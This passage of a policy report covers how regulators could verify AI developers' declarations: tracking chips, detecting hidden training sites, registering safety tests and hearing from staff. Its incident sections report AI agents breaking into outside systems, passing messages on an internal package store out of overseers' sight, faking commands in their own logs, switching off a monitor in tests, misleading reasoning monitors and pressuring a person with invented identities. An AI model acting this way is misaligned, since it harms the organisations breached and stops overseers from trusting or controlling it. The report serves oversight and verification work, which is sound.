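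| Part of a declared site | Count chips and meter the whole building | Match chips on the floor to purchases | Very little |
| An unknown site | Demand shipping and electricity records, and ask intelligence agencies | Follow spending on land, buildings and power | Study satellite images, permits and trade data |
| Many small sites | Add up records from all suppliers and providers | Add up all spending on chips and rent | Search trade and procurement records |

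### Rented chips and partners' sites

At a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million chip-hours for the hidden run would cost about $138 million. Someone has to pay for them, so an auditor can list every supplier that received more than, say, $1 million during the period and find out what each one provided.

Audited accounts are not enough by themselves, because financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. A $138 million compute bill is less than 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026. A company could record a bill of that size under the wrong heading and still have accounts that fairly describe its finances.

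Cloud providers can help by identifying their customers. Banks have long had to establish who controls an account and where the money comes from, under "know your customer" rules. When the verifier writes to a cloud provider, it should ask the provider to search its accounts by owner, director, billing address and source of payment, since an account may be in a contractor's name. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only two call for compute providers to identify their customers.

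Group accounts normally include the subsidiaries a company controls, but not the assets of a partner in which it holds a small stake. Such a partner might provide computing in return for shares or access to a model, so there may be no rental bill to find. The auditor should therefore also read the investment and licensing contracts to see which of them allow another company to train models for the developer or hold its weights.

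### Undeclared chips inside a declared site

A declared building can contain chips that the declaration leaves out. Many data centres use colocation, where several companies rent racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Lawfare reports that colocation accounts for roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity and that tenants swap servers constantly. A verifier who sees only the racks rented in the developer's name could miss others that the developer uses under a different tenant's name.

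A verifier can look for undeclared compute by counting every chip in the building, recording the serial numbers, and getting the landlord's list of tenants. The verifier can also measure the electricity entering the building and subtract what the declared halls and known tenants use.

Satellite images are of little use for finding 32,000 undeclared chips in a very large data centre. The AI company xAI's first large data centre, Colossus, has 200,000 chips and draws about 300 megawatts (MW), or 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 32,000 chips draw about 48 MW, roughly 5% of the 946 MW that Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 for Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating. Epoch AI estimates power from the size and number of cooling fans visible in images. Its researchers told TechSpot that the result can vary by as much as a factor of two depending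 on fan speed, which is too imprecise to reveal an extra 5%.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. It is therefore much easier to count the chips made than the buildings that might contain them.

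For a single developer, the verifier compares the chips that suppliers shipped with those it can find. Suppose suppliers sent 440,000 chips to the invented developer and its affiliates. The verifier locates the 400,000 that the developer owns (it rents the other 100,000), and receipts show that it scrapped 8,000. This leaves

440,000 − 400,000 − 8,000 = 32,000 chips,

which is enough for the hidden run. The missing chips may be in a warehouse or on their way back to the manufacturer under warranty, but the verifier can go and look. Manufacturers' records don't cover second-hand sales, so the verifier should also check the developer's capital spending for payments to resellers.

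Outsiders can make a similar comparison for the whole world, with much less precision. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. But the sites it had mapped held only 15% of all the chips, so researchers know who owns most of the chips but not which buildings they are in.

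The smuggling of chips to China, against American export rules, gives some idea of how many chips can escape such records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggled computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is about as fast as one of the invented developer's chips. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, prosecutors and journalists had found traces of less than half of the smuggled computing power.

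Researchers can look for missing chips by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove that chips were diverted. The research group C4ADS (2026) used trade, company and Chinese government records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Investigators with legal powers can pursue much larger cases. American prosecutors accuse a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company, Fortune (2026) reported. He has pleaded not guilty.

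An AI company that can buy chips legally doesn't need to smuggle them, and its suppliers have little reason to lie about the sales. Supplier records should therefore be considerably more complete for such a company than for the chip trade with China.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could eventually let a verifier check where a chip is. Servers around the world send signals to the chip, and the verifier times its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives a reply within a thousandth of a second of sending its signal, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from that server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so the method probably needs more secure chips than those in use today.

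### Electricity, permits and images

If the 32,000 chips are together at an unknown site, the developer needs 48 MW to power them and may apply for a grid connection or for permission to run generators. Epoch AI's researchers combine land-use maps, gas turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment, according to the news site 404 Media. They found that xAI powered Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, with turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A search of Tennessee permits alone would have missed the turbines.

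An electricity company can also look for customers that use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, day and night. This rules out offices, but not refrigerated warehouses, some factories or cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady 48 MW load is therefore a reason to ask who the customer is, but little evidence of what they use the power for.

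Cooling equipment is the most useful clue on satellite images. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits entirely into a 12-metre container.

*How to Catch a GPU* relies on a test by Clymer (2025), who trained software to recognise data centres from above. The software identified every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. The 48 MW site is well above this threshold, but if the developer spread the run over a year, it would need only 8,000 chips and about 12 MW, which is barely above it. One small test is weak evidence for a sharp limit at 10 MW, and none of these figures allows for deliberate concealment.

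A series of images can show when construction began and roughly how much cooling the site has. Thermal images may also show whether the equipment is giving off heat. But chips training an undeclared model give off the same kind of heat as chips answering customers' questions, so images can reveal a site without showing whether anyone is training a model there. They also don't show who rents the chips, which the verifier has to learn from the landlord, the electricity contract or a visit.

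Good Authority describes how private organisations have used commercial satellite images to reveal undisclosed Chinese missile sites. A missile site has an obvious purpose, but an AI data centre may be entirely lawful.

Intelligence agencies can combine images with intercepted messages and human sources. In 2025 CNAS, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the US Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to collect information on the scale and location of chip smuggling and share leads with companies. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence is, and note that third parties find it hard to check. A regulator could use an agency's tip to decide where to inspect, but would need other evidence for a public finding.

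### Training spread over many small sites

Images and electricity records are much less useful for finding chips that are spread across several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each would draw about 4.8 MW per site, less than any site the software reliably recognised. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

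The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that a ban on training across a network can be hard to enforce. If each site is below the reporting threshold, an inspector who finds one may see nothing unlawful about it.

Training a model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before sharing a compressed summary of the changes. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way. About 20 copies exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compression made each update 146 times smaller.

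This result makes the speed limits in the previous section less effective. For a model with a trillion weights, the same compression would reduce an update to about 27 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry that in less than four minutes, compared with more than four hours for the uncompressed update.

But Covenant-72B is far smaller than the leading models, and a large run would need many more copies. Its developers also did not compare it with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much extra compute the method needs. Any extra compute adds to the chip-hours the verifier can look for.

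The balance of chips works equally well however many sites there are. In the earlier example, 32,000 chips are missing whether they are in one building or ten. Tracking payments also works equally well, provided the verifier adds them all up. Once the verifier finds one small site, it can look for others with the same owner, chip supplier or maintenance company. Records of network traffic may also link sites that exchange data at regular intervals.

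### When the same capability needs less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may later take only a tenth as many, and a developer could then train it without having to declare it.

Suppose a regulator wants to detect, three years from now, the training of a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The size of the site needed depends on how fast training methods improve. The rates below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the same chips and a 90-day run.

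| Time for the required compute to halve | Operations needed after three years | Chips | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 11,300 | 17 MW |
| 12 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 6 MW |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 | 0.75 MW |

Satellite images might still reveal the site in the first row. The site in the last row would use about as much power as many ordinary commercial buildings. Far more organisations could afford 500 chips than 32,000, so the verifier would also have more suspects.

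It is hard to estimate how fast software is really improving. Reported savings from distillation alone differ by a factor of 20. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Plan A* that a tenfold cut in computing power would make a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. It attributes most of that uncertainty to not knowing the current rate of software improvement.

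A regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve, but then it has to find smaller violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. At the invented developer's speed, a run of 10^24 operations needs 320 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^22 needs about three chips for the same period. No satellite image would reveal either. Rules this strict depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips are, so the proposal includes tracking them.

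Asking for more in the declaration is easier for a domestic regulator. If the developer must list every run above 10^24 operations, as in the testable declaration earlier, the regulator will have a record of any declared run that later turns out to matter. It still won't be able to find a small undeclared run from outside.

### Would anyone notice a secret project?

Most published estimates concern states. The AI Futures Project estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly keep back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute in *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, both governments act competently, and the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

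The forecasters' median estimate was 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers them later. That is a tiny share of the world's chips in the scenario, but 47 times as many as the hypothetical developer needs for its hidden run. The forecasters stress that their team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

These figures describe how much a state could hide but not how soon someone would find it. If a hidden site had a 10% chance of discovery each month (an invented figure), a three-month run would have a 73% chance of finishing unnoticed, but the site would have only an 8% chance of staying secret for two years. A verifier is therefore much more likely to find a site that a company uses for one model after another than to interrupt a single run. Building the site adds months in which someone might notice it.

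Experts who are optimistic about verification do not claim that inspectors would find every chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to trace about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, which would make some concealment tolerable.

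*How to Catch a GPU* is less optimistic about detection. It concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively conceals them, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 32,000 chips are within that range. The paper acknowledges that it has little evidence about deliberate concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public research suggests.

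The two views are partly compatible. A state might be unable to hide enough chips to overtake its rivals but able to hide enough for dozens of training runs at today's legal threshold. The views differ mainly on how long a small secret project would stay harmless. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements between countries that do not trust each other become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model.

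If a company keeps its chips in its home country, a regulator can demand its suppliers' records, so the doubts about states matter less. They matter much more when a developer uses a partner's data centre in a country whose government won't answer the regulator's questions. The best evidence may then be the developer's own contracts and payments.

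## Checking that safety findings were not withheld

Compute accounting does little to reveal a withheld safety finding. A test that runs on eight chips for four hours uses 32 chip-hours, less than a millionth of the 35 million chip-hours left unexplained in the invented developer's annual balance.

Scanning the storage system won't reveal a finding if its only trace is a chat message or one engineer's opinion that a result looked odd. A developer that tests very little can also disclose everything it knows and still leave the verifier unaware of a serious danger, because nobody has looked for it.

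### Five steps from test to report

Before a regulator hears of a problem, someone at the company has to test the model or watch it work, notice the problem, record it, tell someone with the authority to act, and report it outside the company. The incidents of 2026 show how a finding can get lost at each step.

Developers miss dangers that their tests don't cover. Claude models broke into outside organisations during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within its scope.

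People may also fail to notice what a test reveals. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the transcripts of those exercises recorded break-ins from April that nobody recognised until 24 July. The company acknowledges that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

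Evidence can disappear before anyone writes it up. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that when the security team rebuilt Artifactory in early July, after an outage, it also cleared the message board. But the team had kept a copy of the old storage.

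OpenAI's main failure was in escalation. In late May, an internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled a second alert on 5 July did not know about the message board or realise what the agents' messages meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

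A company may also know about a problem and not report it. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The timeline doesn't include the date Google found out, so Google may have disclosed the hacks late because it learned of them late.

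If 90% of findings survived each of the five steps (an invented figure), about 59% would reach the regulator (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). To learn where findings are lost, the verifier needs a different record for each step: test plans, transcripts, logs, internal tickets and filed reports.

### Registering tests in advance

Selective reporting, the old "file-drawer" problem of unwelcome results going unpublished, is easiest when nobody outside the company knows how many results there were. The developer can prevent this suspicion by registering every planned test before anyone knows the result. Each entry should give

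- the fingerprint of the model's weights,
- the question that the test should answer,
- the number of runs and the pass mark,
- the conditions for stopping early, and
- the person responsible.

A company that doesn't want to describe an unreleased model or a secret test to outsiders can give the verifier a dated digital fingerprint of the test plan and show the plan itself later. If someone has lowered the pass mark in the meantime, the plan won't match the fingerprint.

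Researchers also need to try things that nobody planned. They can, provided that the software numbers those runs too and labels them as unplanned.

A company could still register only easy tests, so the verifier should compare the registered tests with the dangers listed in the company's safety framework and expect at least one serious test for each. If the framework lists loss of control as a danger but the company registered no test for it, the verifier should report the gap, even though nobody has withheld a finding.

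### Matching plans to results

Suppose the developer registered 120 tests for the last quarter of 2026. The verifier looks for each test's result in the test logs and then in the safety reports.

| What the verifier finds | Tests |
|---|---:|
| One complete run, with its result in a safety report | 97 |
| Several complete runs, with only one result in a report | 8 |
| A run that stopped early | 9 |
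| No run | 6 |

The eight repeated tests need attention first. If chance variation gives a borderline model a 50% chance of passing a test, three attempts give it a

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

chance of passing at least once. A developer that reports only the best attempt will usually report a pass. There may be a good reason for repeating a test, such as a bug in the first version, but the report should give all the results and the reason.

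Seven of the nine stopped runs failed within minutes because of hardware faults. Staff stopped the other two after 60 of 200 attempts, by which point the model had switched off its monitor four times. That is 6.7%, above the 5% at which a checkpoint fails under the company's rule. The company can't say the model failed the full test, but the partial result is a finding and belongs in the report.

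Four of the six tests that never ran were for a model the company had abandoned. The team dropped the other two to meet a release date. The verifier should ask who approved dropping them and whether the company released the model without them.

### Drafts, logs and tickets

Safety reports go through several drafts, so the verifier can ask for a report's full history and list every result, warning or reservation that was later removed or weakened. It then asks who made each change and why. The reason may be legitimate, such as correcting a mistake or removing details that would help an attacker. But if "the model deceived its monitor" became "the model gave inconsistent answers" after a manager's comment, the verifier should read the underlying transcript.

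The verifier should also have people outside the original team search the logs again, because a first search can miss incidents. Anthropic began with 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three break-ins. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, the outside testing organisation, discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

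Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search knew what the four looked like. Planting unfamiliar incidents or comparing independent reviewers, as described earlier, would give a better estimate of what the search missed.

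Using AI models to review other models also carries a risk, because the reviewer may believe false claims in the transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which persuaded the monitors that it was doing no real harm. But when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the computer's responses one at a time, without what came before, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. A verifier could therefore give one reviewer the full transcripts and another only the actions and responses. Using a different company's model and having people read a random sample would also help.

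Finally, for each incident ticket, security alert and complaint from outsiders, the verifier looks for a matching report that the company filed or a written reason for not filing one. A ticket is an entry in the software that staff use to track a problem until someone resolves it.

Outsiders hold some of the best records. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company behind Artifactory, about a vulnerability that OpenAI's agents had exploited. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack 15 days later. A verifier who had seen the notice to JFrog could have asked how OpenAI discovered the flaw. Irregular would be another useful source, since it was involved in tests during which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta attacked real companies.

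### The incidents of 2026

The table gives the dates of the main incidents and how they came to light. "Not public" means neither the company's public accounts nor press reports of them establish the date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Public disclosure | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | The victim, then an OpenAI security alert |
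| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's search, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August | September | Anthropic's preparations for METR's review |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Not public; government told 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI told the government, and the prime minister told the public |
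| Gemini hacks three companies | May | Not public | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

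A verifier can't treat a lack of complaints as good evidence that nothing happened, because most victims in these cases noticed nothing. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations that its models had breached, and the two it reached had not detected the activity. In the Australian case, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The government learned of the intrusion 84 days later and said that the agent had not accessed personal information.

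Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, so almost all of the delay came before anyone there knew about them. A legal deadline that starts on the day of discovery does not shorten that kind of delay. A rule requiring companies to review the transcripts of risky tests within, say, 30 days would have exposed the April breaches in May, if the reviewers had recognised them. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress called the roughly three-month gap troubling and objected that Anthropic had not provided information they had requested.

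Disclosures made quickly can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is whether models behave as their developers intend. It wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims and described two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. A regulator with only the July post would have known about only some of the incidents and had a misleading explanation for them.

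More cases from the summer became public in the autumn. The Associated Press reports that outside researchers at Transluce found signs of failed attempts on 28 May and 9 June to hack a Canadian government website. The researchers reported the attempts to the government on 28 September but could not confidently link them to OpenAI. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam.

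On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, Cert-In, announced that AI companies had voluntarily told it about models that reached the live systems of several Indian organisations. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the models read business records, including personal data, and that none of the organisations had detected them. Eight days later, Anthropic published its review of another case from the summer. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware.

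IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, an AI security vendor. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The list can't include incidents that are still secret, so the typical delay across all incidents is probably longer.

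### METR's investigation

Outsiders rarely get to examine an incident inside a developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

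The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away.

OpenAI and METR also agreed to leave out several subjects, including the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. METR therefore could not check whether OpenAI had withheld findings about these subjects. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had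 more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR's check for missing transcripts is a good model for other verifiers. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. To test the larger set, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so the data included a little over 90% of the activity.

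Another weakness of the transcripts was that the agents had tried to falsify them, and more than 7% contained faked commands. All the successful fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out that agents had deleted or altered other records. Developers should therefore keep at least one log that their models cannot access.

METR had so much text to read that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model often accepted an agent's own account of what it was doing, and it missed a large amount of data while preparing one draft chart. METR expects there are other errors it did not catch.

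The Decoder reports that METR has said a fuller investigation would also look for causes in the model's training and could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### What outsiders can check from public documents

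Most outsiders have only what developers publish. Two audits from 2026 estimated how much of it anyone could verify. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% (about 13) could be verified directly from the information released with them. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test procedures and lack of access to the material needed to check a result.

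Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards (short documents that accompany models) and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

The two percentages aren't comparable, because the audits used different documents and scales. They also measure whether a verifier could confirm what a developer wrote, so they are weak evidence about what it left out. A developer could give good evidence that a model passed a test without disclosing that the result was the best of five attempts. But details such as the exact model version and number of runs, which would have made more claims verifiable, would also make a missing result easier to notice.

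### What registration changed in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how selective reporting distorts the evidence. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US drug regulator's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about the same trials. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

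| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

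They could make the comparison because companies had to register their trials and planned analyses with the FDA to use them for drug approval. The FDA's list of trials therefore did not depend on the results. The FDA also had the original plans, which helped to expose the 11 trials that journals presented as positive.

In 2005 leading medical journals began to require public registration before a trial enrolled its first patient. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American heart disease trials. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when the main American public registry opened, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 later trials. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall, but researchers who have to name their main measure in advance can't quietly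 replace it with one that gave a better result.

Registration lets others see that a result is missing, though it does not force a company to publish a bad one. An AI regulator with a register of planned tests could make the same comparison as Turner and colleagues without waiting years for the files.

### What an amnesty changed in the chemical industry

Registration can't recover results that companies failed to report before it began. For those, the American chemical industry offers a better precedent. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. Like many AI incident rules, this lets the company make the first decision about whether its information must be reported.

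By the early 1990s, the EPA suspected that companies had many unreported studies in their files. The legal penalty could reach $25,000 for each day of delay, so a study that was 1,000 days late could cost up to $25 million. A company that found an unreported study therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet. In 1991 the EPA offered an amnesty called the Compliance Audit Program. Companies that searched their files and handed over the studies they should have reported would pay a fixed penalty per study, capped at $1 million per company.

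More than 120 companies joined and handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. The cap probably helped, because once a company reached it, each further study cost nothing. The cap also gave companies a reason to include doubtful cases, so the total is not a count of concealed dangers. Still, the agency's files had clearly been missing a lot of material that ordinary enforcement had not obtained.

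An AI regulator could offer a similar three-month amnesty. Developers would search their logs and tickets, hand over unreported findings, and pay a small fixed penalty. They would face the full penalty for anything discovered later. That threat has to be credible, however. If a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover an old finding, California's maximum fine of $1 million amounts to an expected cost of $50,000. Few companies would have a financial reason to accept an amnesty with a higher penalty than that. The amnesty would also bring in only findings that the law already required companies to report, and current laws leave out many of the most informative ones.

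### Would full disclosure backfire?

Arnold and Llerena's warning about risk assessments also applies to tests, because a company that must disclose every bad result may run fewer or easier tests. Outside investigators face a similar pressure. METR acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected its judgement when it edited its report and negotiated redactions, although it stands by its conclusions.

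Regulators could also receive more material than they can read. Even after Anthropic's first scan, 9.2 million transcripts remained for review. If developers sent all such material to a regulator, the few serious cases would be very hard to find.

Both problems become smaller if reports go to different readers according to how serious they are:

| What the developer reports | Who receives it | When |
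|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, including attacks on outsiders | The regulator, with a public summary once it is safe | Within days |
| Failed tests, near misses and events that managers decided not to report | The regulator, in confidence | Every quarter |
| The register of all tests, with every result | The verifier, on request, with fingerprints lodged in advance | Continuously |

Under this scheme, the invented developer's regulator would receive the failures, the two partial results and the three events that managers rejected, rather than 120 sets of test results every quarter. The verifier would sample the rest to check that nobody had misclassified a failure. A Senate bill would require something like part of the second row, since the bill covers attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to CNA.

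To keep companies testing, the regulator could set a minimum list of tests and impose no penalty for bad results reported on time. It would penalise developers that register a test and then drop it without explanation. A developer would then risk more by skipping a test than by failing it. Developers might still choose weak methods, so someone with technical skill has to review the test plans.

Journalists and researchers, who uncovered several of the 2026 cases, can't check confidential reports. An early version of California's SB 53 would have made the reports on internal use public, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition from companies, according to Transformer. Confidential reporting therefore needs a regulator with enough staff to read the reports and the power to demand the transcripts behind them.

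## Hearing from staff: whistleblowers and interviews

A developer can keep a model off its register, relabel the bills and delete the test results, but the people who trained the model will still remember it. Any of them could reveal it, even if it isn't in any record a verifier can obtain.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: national intelligence work, whistleblower programmes and interviews. Whistleblowers deliberately report wrongdoing or danger in their own organisation, but staff may also reveal a violation by accident in an interview. None of the three layers needs new technology, so a verifier could start using them quickly. They also support the technical checks, because a developer needs people to tamper with chips or meters, and each of those people is another possible witness.

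A large model has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as product staff, suppliers and the people who build and maintain data centres.

### What a report needs to contain

Suppose an employee of the invented developer writes, "In November we trained a model called Heron on rented chips at a partner's site, and it isn't in Annex B." The verifier can read the partner's contract, ask for the site's electricity bills and search the storage system for "Heron". If the employee writes only that managers don't take safety seriously, the verifier has nothing to search for, even if the complaint is true.

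A useful report would give

- a code name, run number, file location or building,
- rough dates and the rough size of the project,
- how the person knows about it, and whether they saw it themselves,
- why they think the developer left it out, and
- which records or colleagues could confirm it.

Employees may struggle most to explain why they think something is missing. Most engineers never see a confidential declaration, so someone who worked on Heron may assume it is on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees view some of their employer's claims in confidence. If the developer doesn't want hundreds of people to read a list of its unreleased models, it could give them a search page that shows only whether a given run number is in the annex.

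The details that help the verifier can also expose the source. If only five people knew about Heron, an anonymous report that names it leaves the company with five suspects. The verifier could avoid mentioning the report and add the partner's site to its next round of random inspections, so that the discovery appears to be chance.

### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the statute's text, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, these employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or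 seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

The developer may not punish such a report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's action, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can intervene before the case is over, and it can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

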